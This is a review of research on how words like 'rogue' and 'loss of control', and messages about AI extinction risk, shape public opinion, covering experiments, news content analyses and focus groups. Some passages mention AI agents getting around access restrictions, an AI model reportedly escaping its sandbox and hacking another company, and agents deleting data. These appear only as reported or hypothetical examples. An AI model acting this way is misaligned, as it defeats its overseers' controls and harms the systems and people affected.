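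This experiment falls short of testing emotive meaning. "Thinks" and "decides" suggest a mind but not a threat, so they are much less emotive than "rogue". The danger text is alarming, but it differs from the others in its subject, its evidence and the people it quotes. The experiment had no version of that text in drier words, so it cannot show whether the language had any effect beyond that of the claims.

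### Trust and blame

Two other experiments on trust also found little overall effect. One of them, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products with or without human-like wording. People were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. The combination of product type and kind of human-like wording seemed to matter more, so opposite effects could have cancelled out in the average.

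Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested the openly approving word "trustworthy". Some philosophers object to applying it to AI because trust assumes good will, which a machine can't have. In June 2024 the study gave one group guidelines for "trustworthy AI" and another guidelines for "reliable AI", then asked the 478 participants about driver-assistance systems. The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI when things went wrong, with average ratings of 3.50 for "trustworthy" and 3.52 for "reliable". But "trustworthy" led people to agree more that such systems care about our well-being and, by a barely significant margin, that they would be easy to learn to use.

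Dorsch and Deroy point out a problem with the finding about caring. Their guidelines said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so participants may have been repeating what they had just read. Their answers may reflect a reasonable inference from the definition of "trustworthy" rather than the word's emotive effect.

Critics such as Navaroli and Higgins care more about blame than trust, and argue that talk of rogue machines lets companies escape blame. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, and human-like wording in the texts they had read made no difference to the ranking. But the harms were unrelated to the texts, and someone who has read that a language model "thinks" might still see no reason to excuse a restaurant whose chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours.

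A closer test describes one event in two ways and asks who was responsible for it. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) told people about an artwork made either by a human artist using AI as a tool or by an AI artist. People held the AI more responsible when it was described as an artist. This supports the critics, but the two descriptions also gave the AI different roles in the story, so they differed in more than wording.

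*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) came closer to changing only the wording. In the study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in the hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., and the text more often described the company as acting. The students then rated responsibility from 1 to 100.

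The wording hardly changed the average blame scores. The AI scored 49.9 when the wording made it the agent and 49.1 when it did not. The company scored 72.1 and 69.3, so it got slightly more blame when the AI was the agent, the opposite of what the critics fear. Petersen and Almor found the predicted pattern after taking the students' experience with AI into account. Students with little experience blamed the AI more and the company less when the AI was the agent.

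This evidence is suggestive at best. The sample was small, and the statistical evidence for the key result about the AI was only moderate (p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor's explanation is that experience protects people from misleading grammar, but this fits badly with the stronger effect on the company's share among the more experienced students. The two versions also differ a little in content, since "made an error" implies that the advice was wrong and "was generated" does not.

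### Words for the technology itself

The best evidence on what people take the basic words to mean comes from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published in 2019. In one experiment, described in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, they showed each person one of four terms without a definition ("artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten products and services use it.

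For nine of the ten applications, all except social robots, the share of people who selected the application depended significantly on the term they saw. Most people who saw "AI" thought that virtual assistants and driverless cars use it but that Google Search and Netflix recommendations do not, although all ten applications used AI or machine learning. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* shows that people who saw "automation" selected about one more application than people who saw "AI", while those who saw "robotics" selected fewer. People asked for their attitude toward "automation" are therefore partly judging different machines from people asked about "AI".

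In a separate experiment in the same survey, people said whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. More than eight in ten agreed, and the choice of words made no significant difference. The statement may have been too easy to accept, which would leave a more alarming word little room to raise agreement.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of public opinion research, seem to conflate these two experiments. They report little difference between the terms when people said which applications use the technologies, and suggest that the terms refer to broadly overlapping ideas. But the similar results came from the question about careful management, while answers about applications differed between the terms in almost every case.

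Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, found that the name given to a decision-making system changed how laypeople perceived it, including how complex they thought it was and how far they trusted it. That doesn't show an emotive effect, because someone who takes an "algorithm" to be simpler than "AI" has formed a belief about the system, perhaps a false one. But it is a reason not to conclude from Hou's results that wording about AI never matters.

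### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares "loss of control", "misalignment", "rogue" or "superintelligence" with a neutral paraphrase. Several projects come close. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* asked about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, plainer names for what people in the field often call AGI and superintelligence, but this doesn't show how people would have responded to the technical names. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test in which 250 people read one of five slightly different definitions of AI, all about finding patterns in data and none about danger.

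In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 48% of Americans were concerned that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 52% were concerned about the possibility of AI bringing humanity to an end. These statements are near-paraphrases, but the four-point gap is small and may come from the difference between "likely" and "possibility" rather than from emotive meaning. There was a larger discrepancy between two questions without any charged words. When asked about support for regulation that slows AI development, 71% supported it, but when asked about opposition, 37% opposed it. These figures add up to 108%, so some people probably agree with whatever the question proposes.

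Rethink Priorities came close to testing an alarming word in a separate study of about 1,400 Americans. The study described work on AI risk to some people as ensuring that advanced AI is safe "through research and regulation", and to others as preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. Across the eight causes in the study, people generally liked the more controversial descriptions less, though the wording made no difference for climate change and pandemics. The organization says it would need further tests to learn whether people disliked the mention of extinction or something else. Campaigners are mostly testing stories. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious rewrote a script on AI safety between two rounds of focus groups, and its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) credits the improvement to a new account of the Hugging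 Face intrusion, not to a new name for it.

The missing experiment would not be hard to design. In a test of the word "rogue", for example, participants would read a short account of an invented incident in which an AI agent gets around a restriction on its internet access to finish a task, and engineers stop it the same day. A random half would read that the agent "went rogue" and the rest that it "exceeded its instructions", with everything else identical. An invented company would be better than OpenAI, because some participants will already have an opinion about what happened in July 2026.

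This alone would not separate feeling from belief, since readers may take "rogue" to mean that the agent was defiant. So half of each group should also read that investigators checked and found no sign that the agent was trying to defy anyone. If "rogue" causes more worry only when this sentence is missing, the extra worry comes from the suggestion of defiance. If it causes as much extra worry when the sentence is there, the word itself is worrying apart from that suggestion. Asking people afterwards what they thought the agent was trying to do would show whether they had believed the sentence.

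To check whether readers infer something from the writer's choice of word, researchers could tell some participants that a computer picked the phrase at random. If the effect of the wording disappeared, it would have come from readers' guesses about the writer. But the instruction might also make participants suspicious of the experiment, so it belongs in a separate group, outside the main test.

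"Loss of control" needs a slightly different version, since it names a kind of situation rather than one agent's action. Participants would read a definition, for example that people can no longer stop or correct an AI system and could regain control only at enormous cost. One group would be told that experts call this "loss of control", another that experts call it "Category B", and a third would see no name. The code name has almost no emotive meaning, so it provides a baseline, and the group without a name shows whether any label changes opinion. "Misalignment" and "superintelligence" could be tested the same way. Two further groups would see "loss of control" or a plain alternative without the definition, to show how people react to the phrase in a headline.

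The survey should ask separately how likely people think such an event is, how it makes them feel, whom they blame and what they want governments to do. According to Dreksler and colleagues, 88% of the survey questions in their collection of 189 studies asked what people know or think about AI, and only 4% asked about emotions. Such surveys could miss a word's strong emotive effect for years.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that matters. For two groups, the usual formula, with a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

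people per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. When opinion is evenly split, a difference of 0.1 is about five percentage points. Testing whether one gap is larger than another, as when the sentence about defiance is supposed to shrink the effect of "rogue", takes four groups, each twice as large.

| Difference to detect | In percentage points | Total for one pair of wordings | Total to compare two gaps |
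|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 10 | 790 | 3,100 |
| 0.1 | about 5 | 3,100 | 12,600 |
| 0.05 | about 2.5 | 12,600 | 50,200 |

A few dozen people would be enough to detect the gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". The gap of about five points between "climate change" and "climate crisis" in the largest American experiment is a more realistic guide, and detecting it would take around 3,000. None of the AI wording experiments described here had that many people in a single comparison. Dorsch and Deroy planned for about 400 people based on a pilot study with 43. With a final sample of 478, they could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. A sensible plan would start with "rogue" and "loss of control", use about 3,100 people for each pair of wordings, and pay for the larger comparison only if a gap appeared.

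### What a single sitting leaves out

All these experiments measured people's views once, usually within minutes of their reading something. Hou and colleagues accept that human-like language could have an effect through repeated exposure, and that even a small shift could matter across a very large population. An influence too weak to detect in 800 people might add up if news coverage repeated the wording every week. It might equally wear off, as readers may stop being frightened by the word "rogue" after years of seeing it applied to agents that deleted a file. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

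These experiments also tend to exclude the people whom a charged word might affect most. Hou and colleagues removed 85 people, most or all of them for failing the comprehension test, and Petersen and Almor removed 35 of 157, some of whom had badly misremembered the story. There are good reasons for this, because someone who didn't read the text can't respond to its wording. But many people see only a headline, where a word such as "rogue" may be nearly all the information they get, while careful readers of seven pages have plenty of other evidence.

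The samples also limit these experiments. Hou's participants came from a paid online panel and were younger and more Democratic than the country, and Petersen and Almor's were students at one university. Among the AI opinion studies in Dreksler's collection with a known sampling method, only 18% drew random samples of the population, and 43% recruited people online without trying to make them representative. Unrepresentative samples matter less for comparing two wordings than for estimating how worried the public is, since both groups come from the same pool. They would matter if wording affected some kinds of people more than others, as "global warming" once affected Republicans more than Democrats.

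A longer experiment could test whether the effects of wording accumulate. Researchers could send volunteers a weekly digest of AI news for six months, randomly assigning each person to a version that always uses "rogue" or "loss of control" or to one that always uses a plainer phrase. They would measure opinion at the start, at the end and some months later. Some volunteers would drop out, and the rest would also see AI news elsewhere, in wording the researchers didn't control. Both problems would tend to hide an effect, so a difference that still appeared would be worth taking seriously.

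## Experiments that change the message about AI risk

Researchers have run many more experiments that change the message about AI risk than experiments that swap one label for another. The message experiments can show whether a text persuades people and whether it shifts their concern from one danger to another, but not how much any word's emotive charge contributed.

Critics of AI companies argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does.

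### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and heads of companies signed it, and critics soon objected. The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that companies back up such warnings with research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They named wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography among the real dangers.

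Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment in tech firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It added that the extinction debate lets company executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves out other communities. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, records that a week later the Washington Post quoted critics who accused people worried about an AI apocalypse of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". Critics were still making the argument in May 2026, when Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

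Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups.

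Participants then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it (the "capability" question). In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In the third, they answered all three questions. If warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, those who read the warnings should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

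| What people rated | Study | Effect of the extinction headlines | Scale | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | +0.28 | 1–5 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 1–5 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.31 | 1–10 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | +0.18 | 1–5 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 1–5 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | +0.14 | 1–10 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | +0.36 | 1–10 | 0.37 |
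| | 3 | +0.07 | 1–10 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | −0.42 | 1–10 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 1–10 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upward because they had committed in advance to testing 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck.

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. They didn't reliably make people think the present dangers were smaller, and in the first study they had the opposite effect. Only one result went the way the critics predicted. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction expected the impact of present harms to be 0.42 points smaller, but after adjustment the result fell just short of the 0.05 significance threshold. Study 3, which was larger and asked each person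 about every statement instead of one picked at random, found a small rise. Working back from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A fall as large as the one in Study 2 therefore looks unlikely among Americans. But Study 3 included no British participants, so it can't show whether the earlier fall came from the British half of Study 2's sample.

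Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, which goes a little beyond what their survey questions measured. People thought catastrophes less likely than present harms, but someone can think a plane crash very unlikely and still worry about it more than about the drive to the airport. People also rated the impact of catastrophes and present harms as about equally significant, which is odd if they had extinction in mind. Perhaps they put both near the top of the scale, or they were picturing something milder.

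### What the ratings leave open

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't stop people caring about bias or lost jobs. But many critics make a different claim. Hanna and Bender wrote about regulators, and the "Distraction Argument", as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets it out, covers resources as well as attention. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and bias eight out of ten, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them, and so does a legislature with time for only one AI bill this year.

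A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may have dropped one about a wrongful arrest to make room for it, and its readers can't become concerned about an arrest they never hear of. The experiments don't measure this effect. The researchers chose the headlines, and the control group saw no stories about present harms, so the stories about extinction didn't replace any.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes much the same distinction. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.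 When the University of Zurich announced the results in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems, a qualification the article's title omits.

The participants also saw their headlines only once, so the ratings can't show whether a year of extinction stories would reduce concern about present harms. The experiments don't address the critics' complaint about people already preoccupied with extinction either. Reading five headlines doesn't make someone a career specialist, who may well neglect other problems in a way that a newspaper reader doesn't.

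The regressions that Hoes and Gilardi discuss also test only whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. People who worry mainly about extinction have the opposite fear, that constant talk of bias and deepfakes makes extinction look like a fantasy. Data from the group that read about present harms could help test this, but the distraction claim doesn't depend on the result.

Hanna and Bender also objected to a phrase, calling "existential risk" fearmongering terminology. Hoes and Gilardi's design can't test that complaint because it didn't include a version of the extinction headlines that made the same claims without the phrase.

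### How far a single text can move opinion

Five headlines shifted people's ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but a longer text can do more. In an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025, some American adults read a mock news article of a little over 400 words. One version, titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", described better diagnoses, more efficient work, facial recognition that improves public safety, and personalized teaching. The other covered the same topics negatively. Instead of describing personalized teaching, for instance, it warned that students might never learn to write and would spend more time with their devices than with teachers. A control group read only the one-sentence definition of AI that all participants read.

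The researchers ran the experiment in May 2024 on a panel matched to the American census for age, gender, education, region and race. People answered on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | After the article on benefits | After the article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life be positive? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
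| Do you support further development? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Is federal regulation important? | no significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | no significant change | +0.31 |

The second and third rows are identical in the published text, although the two questions are different. This may be a coincidence or a mistake.

The article on risks moved opinion at least twice as far as the article on benefits. People may give more weight to bad news, but the researchers tested only one article of each kind, and the one on risks may have been better written or more specific. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, a filter that could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who read about benefits and 877 who read about risks.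 If the groups started out equal in size, the study lost many more readers than controls, and the readers who stayed may have been unusually attentive or interested in AI. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem, because both passed through the same filter. They differed by 1.2 points on AI's effects and 0.9 on support for its development, which is a large gap for a few minutes' reading.

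People who read about AI's risks also became about 0.2 points less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, even though the article was about AI and not science in general. Their concern seems to have spread from AI to science itself. This isn't the distraction that critics of extinction talk describe, because readers did not become less worried about AI.

An earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested single sentences about AI and found much smaller effects. Some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it brought many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% after the first sentence, 55% after the second and 58% among people who read neither. Some participants saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films, but these made no difference to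 opinion. The pictures come closer than any of the texts to adding feeling without adding a claim. But most people know that a film villain is invented, so a frightening picture may be easier to dismiss than a frightening word in a news report.

Longer texts seem to have larger effects. On the questions where the shifts were clearest, Hoes and Gilardi's five headlines moved answers by 6% or 7% of the width of the scale, and the article on risks moved them by 13%. Hou and colleagues' text about danger, which was several excerpts long, shifted opinion about AI's effect on society by 10%. These figures come from different questions and samples, and Hou's is a change from the same people's answers before reading instead of a difference from a control group, so they show a rough pattern at best.

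Live argument may change people's views more than any of these texts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University before and after a talk about existential risk from AI and a conversation between two sides. The median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew the subject well changed their views less, which suggests that the others were responding to arguments that were new to them.

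The Harvard result can't be generalized to the public, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and already put the danger at even odds before anyone spoke. There was also no comparison group, so some of the rise may come from people giving the answer that seemed expected. The result does show that an extinction message can change some listeners' views a great deal.

### Which dangers people find compelling

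In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk.

The study used best-worst choice, also called maximum difference scaling, to find which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw four of the messages, picked at random, and chose the most and the least compelling. They did this 15 times with different sets. Unlike with ordinary ratings, nobody can call every message "very compelling". Each answer also settles five of the six possible comparisons between the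 four messages. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown.

In its simplest form, the score for a message is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times in this test. A hypothetical message that people picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times would score (1,200 − 700) / 3,500, or about +0.14. A score of zero means people picked the message as best and as worst equally often.

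Of the six themes, jobs performed best and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. In their summary, Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". But in their detailed results, it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

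Every set produces one best and one worst message, so the scores for all 18 messages average about zero, and some theme has to finish last even if it is persuasive. A campaigner can use the ranking to decide which of these messages to choose first, but it doesn't show whether the last one would have had a good effect on its own. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, while 57% in Seismic's five-country survey were concerned about jobs. People therefore seem about equally worried when asked about each danger separately. Jobs rank higher when people have to choose, though the polls and the messages described the dangers differently.

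People can also find a message compelling without being persuaded by it. An office worker who already fears for her job may pick the message about jobs every time without changing her mind about anything, while a message that taught her something new might seem less compelling at first and still change her mind. To measure persuasion, researchers have to show people a message and then compare their opinions with those of people who didn't see it, as Hoes and Gilardi did. Participants in the Seismic test also only predicted their own behavior, and none of them actually signed a petition. The focus groups gave a reason to doubt the prediction for jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

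Three messages per theme is also very few. One of the mental health messages, about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that without it the theme would have averaged about zero. The existential risk result is likewise based on three sentences. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a small part of the range of possible messages.

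They openly advocate mobilizing the public so that governments regulate AI, and they think the danger of extinction is real. Before the test, they argued that extinction is a bad subject for campaigns because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to what touches their own lives. They concede that they had no direct experimental evidence that any of these tendencies affects how people respond to AI. The result matched what they already believed, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though they had no obvious interest in finding that their gravest concern does not move people.

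Trippenbach and colleagues propose to win support by raising concerns about jobs and children, and then to steer that support toward rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. Critics of extinction talk fear that it takes attention from present harms, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues hope that attention to present harms will also help reduce the risk of extinction. They admit that it might not. A campaign about chatbots and suicide might lead only to age limits for chatbots.

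### Warnings from company leaders and a real incident

Dial tests that Engagious ran in the summer of 2026 suggest another reason warnings of catastrophe are ineffective. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script to show what they like and dislike. Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, the first on July 28 and 29 and the second on August 13 and 20.

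The script argued for safety rules. It covered present problems, including lost jobs and harm to children, then future catastrophes, and then proposed government measures. In the first round, it supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story of the Hugging Face intrusion came out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of it. Most participants had not heard of the intrusion, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says catastrophes no longer sounded like implausible fearmongering.

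This makes sense as an ordinary response to evidence. When a company chief warns about the company's own product, listeners can't easily tell whether the warning is sincere or a way of advertising the product's power. An account of software breaking into another company gives them something to judge. If this explanation is right, existential risk may have done poorly in the Seismic test partly because the test took place nine months before the intrusion, when campaigners had no comparable incident to describe.

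The evidence for the effect is thin, however. Focus groups are small, often around ten people, and Engagious's summary gives neither the number of participants nor any scores. There was also no control group. A proper test would have randomly assigned people in the same week to hear the script with the executives or the script with the incident. The second round instead came at least two weeks after the first, and the script had changed in other ways. Engagious had replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly, with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which did much better. It had also added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes, or news about AI in the meantime, could have made listeners more receptive.

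Engagious was also looking for a message that works. It tested an optimistic script too, which it called "opposition", so its judgment that the optimists' arguments were weak deserves some caution.

Participants already supported six proposed measures in the first round, whether or not they were worried about future catastrophes, so this finding doesn't depend on comparing the rounds. Concern about present problems or distrust of the companies may have been enough for them to support the measures. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of more regulation. Some liberals in the second round doubted that companies would obey the rules or that governments would enforce them competently.

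Participants in the second round also compared the intrusion with films such as 2001: A Space Odyssey and Terminator. Engagious thinks its script may have prompted this by mentioning Hollywood. The script's account was not neutral either, since Engagious summarizes it as a model "escaping" its sandbox, hacking others and engaging in deception. A second version of the script could have tested whether a drier account of the same events would have horrified as many people.

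## News coverage and public attention over time

People usually encounter phrases such as "rogue AI" in the news, a few at a time over several years, but most experiments on AI messages tested people in a single sitting. News archives, search records and repeated opinion polls cover the longer period. They can show which words the press used, when coverage changed and whether public attention changed at about the same time. They are weaker evidence about causes than experiments, because readers were not randomly assigned to newspapers.

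### How researchers measure the tone of coverage

In a content analysis, researchers choose a sample of outlets, dates and search terms, then turn the large body of text they collect into counts. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search returned 48,201 articles, including some about Air India. They then had a language model list three central topics for each article and kept the 8,924 articles for which AI was one of the three.

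Next, people or software code the text, sorting it into categories according to set rules. Two people often code the same passages separately to check how often they agree. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), two coders agreed on more than 75% of sentences about danger, but on only 60% to 65% of sentences that might attribute human qualities to AI. The coder with a background in computer science tended to see established technical terms where the social scientist saw a claim about a mind.

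Sentiment scoring is a kind of coding that rates how positive or negative a text is. The simplest method uses a dictionary of words that someone has already marked as positive or negative:

tone = (positive words − negative words) / all words

If a sentiment dictionary marks "death" and "rogue" as negative, the invented headline "Chatbot linked to teenager's death" scores −1/5, or −0.2, and another, "Rogue AI rewrites menu", scores −1/4, or −0.25. The first score is negative because somebody died, which any accurate headline would have to say. The second is negative only because the writer chose the word "rogue". A sentiment score combines how grim the event is with how emotive the wording is, and averaging over thousands of articles can't separate the two.

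Software that analyzes whole sentences does better than a dictionary, but it has the same problem, since a death is bad news however calmly a reporter describes it. To isolate the wording, researchers would have to compare reports of the same event from different outlets. None of the large studies described here did that.

### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Fear of losing control of AI appeared in the press long before chatbots became popular. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 years of New York Times articles by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who found growing concern about loss of control as well as hope for benefits such as better health care. Most studies of coverage before ChatGPT found it favorable overall, according to a literature review by Ryazanov and colleagues.

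Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, most of them based in the United States, Britain or India. Software labeled the kinds of situation, such as someone giving a warning, described in each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The number of articles rose from 132 a month before the launch to 842 a month after it.

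Labels related to danger rose from 1.76% of all labels to 2.19%. The two coders read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Sentences about vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled.

The increase was concentrated in a few kinds of language. The share of labels for warnings tripled and the share for risky situations nearly doubled, but the shares for catastrophes, killing, attacks and weapons did not change significantly. The press was writing about danger more often without using noticeably more violent words. "Warn" also accurately described what several prominent people were doing. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and in May Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers. Some of the increase must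 have come from more people giving warnings.

Anthropomorphic sentences, which gave AI a role such as thinker or speaker, fell from 3.22% of the total to 2.33%. Before the launch, more than a fifth of them came from one cliché, in which an image generator shows what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. The number of anthropomorphic sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011 because there was so much more news about AI. A reader of general news would therefore have seen them more often than before, even though they made up a smaller share of AI coverage.

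Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, studied 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers over the same 12 months. Negative headlines became 59% more common and positive ones 26% less common, though positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones. The researchers distrusted sentiment scores because even a person would find some headlines hard to classify, such as one in El País about using AI to detect breast cancer in the poorest women. So they built an "AI anxiety" index from nine features of a headline. A headline scores higher if, for example, it presents AI as the one acting, refers to the future, or names few real people and places.

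The index rose 11% overall after the launch, with a 61% rise in regional papers and a 7% fall in national ones. The regional figure may exaggerate the change. By the study's counts, about three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch came from La Voz de Galicia, the calmest of the ten papers, compared with about a third afterwards. If the index pools all the regional headlines, this shift alone would have raised the regional average.

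The index doesn't isolate emotive charge either. Sanguinetti and Palomo designed it to detect a mistaken picture of AI as autonomous and independent of people. But when an AI agent deletes a company's database, an accurate headline may well have the agent as its subject, and the index will count that headline as a sign of anxiety.

Piper and Pearman instead asked two language models to state the moral of each article and give keywords for it. Keywords such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed" were distinctive of North American articles. This might reflect a particular North American worry about AI or a gloomier style of journalism, so Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that had come up in the search but were not mainly about AI. In North America, an estimated 33% of the articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of the others. North American coverage of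 AI was therefore more negative than AI coverage elsewhere, but less negative than the same newspapers' coverage of other topics.

North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to have a cautionary moral, and the gap shrank to five points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative sentiment. That adjustment may remove too much, because the same two models rated both the moral and the sentiment of each article, and a story whose moral is about greed will naturally seem negative. The remaining five points are probably a low estimate of how much caution is specific to AI.

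*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted news articles from several countries into standard categories of AI risk and found that the amount of coverage varied significantly by country for every category except privacy and security. Readers in different countries therefore learn about different dangers, even where they use the same words for them.

Samuel, Khanna and colleagues (2025) analyzed nearly 70,000 headlines to examine how alarmist language contributes to negative public views of AI. Even a sample this large can't establish that effect unless it is compared with evidence about the people who read the headlines.

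### Searches and money

Trippenbach and colleagues used search data to ask whether warnings of extinction had caught the public's interest. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement on extinction and that year's international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then jumped when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots, including the death of the teenager Adam Raine.

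Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to harms they can picture happening to their own families. This is plausible, but search data are a crude measure of concern. Somebody frightened of extinction may type "will AI kill us all" instead of the specialist term "AI extinction". Google also reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a late spike makes everything before it look tiny. Other AI news from the same weeks may also have contributed to the rise.

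Still, the jump fits poorly with the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. More than two years after the extinction statement, reports of a present harm could still produce a burst of interest in regulating AI.

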